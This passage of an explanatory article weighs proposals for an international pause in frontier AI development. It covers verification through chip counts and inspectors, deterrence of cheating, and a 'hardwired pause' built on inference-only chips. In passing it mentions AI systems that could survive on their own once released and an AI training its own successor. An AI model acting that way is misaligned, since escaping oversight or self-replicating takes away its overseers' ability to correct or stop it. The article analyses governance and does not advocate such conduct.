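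*AI breakout time* suggests setting the limit by how long a cheater would need to build something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran likewise aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. If inspectors would need three months to discover a secret AI project and governments another six months to stop it, the pause would have to begin while dangerous AI was still more than nine months away.

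Pausing too early also carries risks. Bostrom warns that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have been useful. Even calling for a pause too soon could discredit the people who called for it if nothing went wrong.

### Can rivals check that each has stopped?

In Plan A, each country declares how much computing power it has. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train AI only in audited facilities. These checks should work fairly well for the largest training runs. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, which would be hard to disguise.

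Research is easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could develop better training methods on a few secret chips and then use them in its monitored data centres. Inspectors could look for signs of this in the training data. They could also scan AI systems' work for forbidden research, but a country can run an existing model on relatively few chips, so scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips.

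AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler method. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies, where they could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and computing records. This would let them enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI that does AI research by itself. However, the access could help a rival copy a company's best ideas, and inspectors cannot check laboratories they do not know about.

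Inspections do not have to catch every violation immediately. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a column that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that governments are playing a repeated game, so a country that cheats today may lose more when the agreement breaks down than it gained by cheating.

In the earlier table of payoffs for two countries, a country got 20 by deploying while its rival refrained, and −10 if both deployed. Suppose that these payoffs recur every year and that, once inspectors catch a cheater, both countries deploy every year from then on. If a government values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, cheating is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for almost four years. At 70 per cent, about 14 months is enough. Deterring more impatient governments therefore requires faster inspections.

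This reasoning fails if cheating could win the race outright, because the cheater would not have to face its rival's response. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage is long enough.

### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

Even if everyone obeys a pause, computing power may keep growing during it. As *Agreements Have a Clock* points out, a country that then decides to cheat can catch up with the most advanced existing technology and pass it faster than it could have when the pause began.

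Suppose, for illustration, that when a pause begins, a country would need two years to build a decisive system in secret with a tenth of its chips. If its computing power doubles every year, a tenth of its chips could do the same work in three months after three years of the pause, and in about three weeks after five. Inspectors who took three months to notice the project would catch it in time at first, but not by the end of the pause. A five-year pause like Plan A's would therefore need either inspections that become much faster or a limit on computing power.

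*The Closing Window* (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible. Governments would struggle to regain control if chip production spread to many more factories, or if developers learned to split training between many sites. Recovery would be almost impossible if somebody released AI systems that could survive on their own, or if new methods made large training runs unnecessary. New chips are much easier to track than chips already sold, which is a reason to start registering chips early.

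*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that any rule might fail if dangerous training runs became small enough. Such runs are very large today, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that secret factories could not make the most advanced chips. It says governments could halt the production of new chips as a last resort.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train advanced AI to making chips that can only run existing models. People could keep using AI, but developers would gradually lose the means to train better systems.

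The proposal relies on a difference between training a model and using it. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's output with a target, works out how to reduce the error, and adjusts the model's weights. When somebody asks the finished model a question, the computer only calculates an answer from fixed weights, a process called inference. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, so even a large number of them could not train a new model efficiently.

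One version of an inference-only chip would have an approved model's weights built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because better models soon make them obsolete. A pause would remove that problem. Chips could also be designed to run only models that had passed safety tests. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that inference-only chips would also stop an AI from training its own successor.

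Very few companies can make the equipment and parts for advanced chips.

| What chipmakers need | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, in Germany |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Almost entirely TSMC, in Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

Each of ASML's advanced machines travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the column by Eichengreen and colleagues. *AI breakout time* adds that governments can trace a $400 million machine more easily than a $40,000 purchase. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could control the supply of new chips, including to countries outside the agreement. China has come closest to building its own supply chain, but it still lacks the most advanced printing machines and needs foreign parts.

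Existing chips are a harder problem, since governments would have to find most of them and monitor their use until inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to reveal the large collections. The authors admit that a pause might not last without a thorough count of these chips.

They think it could last a decade or more because cheating would have to happen on such a large scale. Training a system far beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a cheater would have to convince the world that those chips were doing ordinary work. The supply of training chips would also shrink over time, which would address much of the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* identifies.

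How long the pause lasts depends heavily on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose training a significantly better system would take 300,000 chips running for a year. If better methods halve that number every year, it falls to about 9,400 after five years and about 300 after ten, which a cheater could hide far more easily. If halving takes two years, a cheater would still need about 9,400 chips after ten years. The pause should slow this progress, because researchers need training chips to test new methods. But the proposal would allow some of these chips in internationally governed research centres, and discoveries there could help cheaters too.

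A hardwired pause would also leave today's models in use, including those that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers might make these models more capable without training them further, by giving them better tools or more time to work on each problem.

The three most detailed proposals differ in when they would begin and end.

| Proposal | When it begins | How others check | When it ends |
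|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | With each much more capable model | Outside evaluators in companies | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Plan A | 2035, at the level of top human experts | Chip counts and audits | 2040 |
| Hardwired pause | When the US and China both want it | Chip counts and monitoring | After about ten years |

### What could one country do alone?

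Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. A leading developer can spend its lead on extra safety work, a government can impose a moratorium on its own developers, or countries can agree on a ban.

Bostrom finds the first option relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but the pause can last only as long as the lead. In his scenarios, a six-month pause just after AGI becomes possible would reduce a 50 per cent risk to about 33 per cent. A short lead could therefore be quite valuable then, but he thought the leading companies were only a few months apart.

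ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says the gap between the United States and China in AI may be larger than it looks. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink.

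Restricting the computing power of American developers would shrink their lead, but perhaps by less than one might expect. If each step forward takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a developer that loses half its computing power falls behind by only about a third of a step.

ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that American restraint would slow China somewhat, though not that it would make China stop. This counts against the assumption in Tan's model that a rival's progress does not depend on what the leader does. Companies that hold back releases can also still develop more dangerous systems internally. A national slowdown may gain some months, but a pause of several years would still need China's cooperation, as both Lifland and the hardwired pause proposal assume.

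### What could go wrong?

A national moratorium could last longer than a company's pause, but Bostrom thinks it could also do more harm. If the government exempted its armed forces, AI research might move into secret military projects that paid less attention to safety. The exemption could also make it easier for leaders to use AI to seize power. An international ban that covered military work could avoid both problems, but if enforcement were weak, AI development would continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret.

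*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global authority powerful enough to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Controls on chip factories and large data centres are far less intrusive than Bostrom's most extreme proposal, which involves watching everyone. But if dangerous training later needed only a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to watch many more people, and the objection would become much stronger.

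The table sets the main dangers beside the proposals that would reduce them.

| Danger | Proposals that would reduce it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Chip counts, audits, inspectors in companies | Secret research, and cheating that wins outright |
| Military AI | An international ban that includes armed forces | Whether states would admit inspectors to military sites |
| Growing computing power | A halt to making training chips | Better training methods |
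| Oppressive enforcement | Controls on a few factories and data centres | Enforcement once training becomes cheap |
| A pause that never ends | Plan A's restart in 2040, the ten-year limit | Who decides whether restarting is safe |

The last danger is a particular problem for the hardwired pause, because the same features that make it hard to break also make it hard to end. After ten years without making training chips, manufacturers might need years to resume. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolies unless governments regulated them. Those companies would then have a reason to lobby for a longer pause.

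Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would work. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The paper credits American protection, more than the treaty, with persuading other countries not to build their own. Supporters of the treaty can reply that the total is still below the 15 to 25 countries that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have the bomb during the 1970s. But four more countries would be too many for a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe if any one of them developed it. The argument about American protection suggests that an AI agreement would depend mainly on what the United States and China were willing to enforce.

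A pause would have economic costs too. On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, 11 per cent. Joel Brookhart, an analyst who covers AI companies, expected their growth not to slow materially, because they could keep selling access to existing models. His view is more plausible for a short pause than for a ten-year one. Bostrom fears that a pause could cause a recession and make countries more likely to fight over what they have.

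Ten years is close to the 9.4-year wait in Bostrom's central case. But safety research might slow down if only a few centres could train new models, and if it slowed enough, the best wait under his formula would be zero. A long pause therefore needs well-funded safety research to justify what people lose by waiting.

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to shape regulation and use it to prevent competition. This is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, but it does not show they are wrong about the danger.

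### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to a pause. Nautilus reported in late 2026 that both governments had refused to slow AI through regulation. Trump wanted to stay ahead of China, and in September he also dismissed the risks and argued that existing laws already stopped companies from creating dangerous technologies. His later agreement with Xi to share information about AI dangers could help with verification, but it does not limit what either country builds.

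The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* says China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Some American proposals could feed that suspicion. Fist and colleagues, for example, want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and a stronger negotiating position. A longer lead would make it easier for the United States to pause alone, but China might be less willing to join an agreement that seemed designed to keep it behind.

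The US government can already act quickly against a single model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including access by foreign citizens in the United States, apparently because of concern that users could bypass its safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the model launched on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. But the restriction covered who could use a finished model, and the government would need other powers to stop a company from training the next one.

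A bill called the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power to shut AI systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that a single official in the Commerce Department would be responsible for enforcement. If that official chose not to act, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently bar the states from stepping in. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a much broader measure that would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States and restrict related exports. That measure could not by itself limit the growth of China's computing power.

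Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure. Fithian says verification technology is still in development and will probably take a while to become reliable, so it might not be ready in time. If both governments suddenly wanted to stop, they might have to begin with something like Bostrom's more modest suggestion, in which each suspends large training runs for a fixed period and lets the other's inspectors confirm that its biggest data centres are idle.
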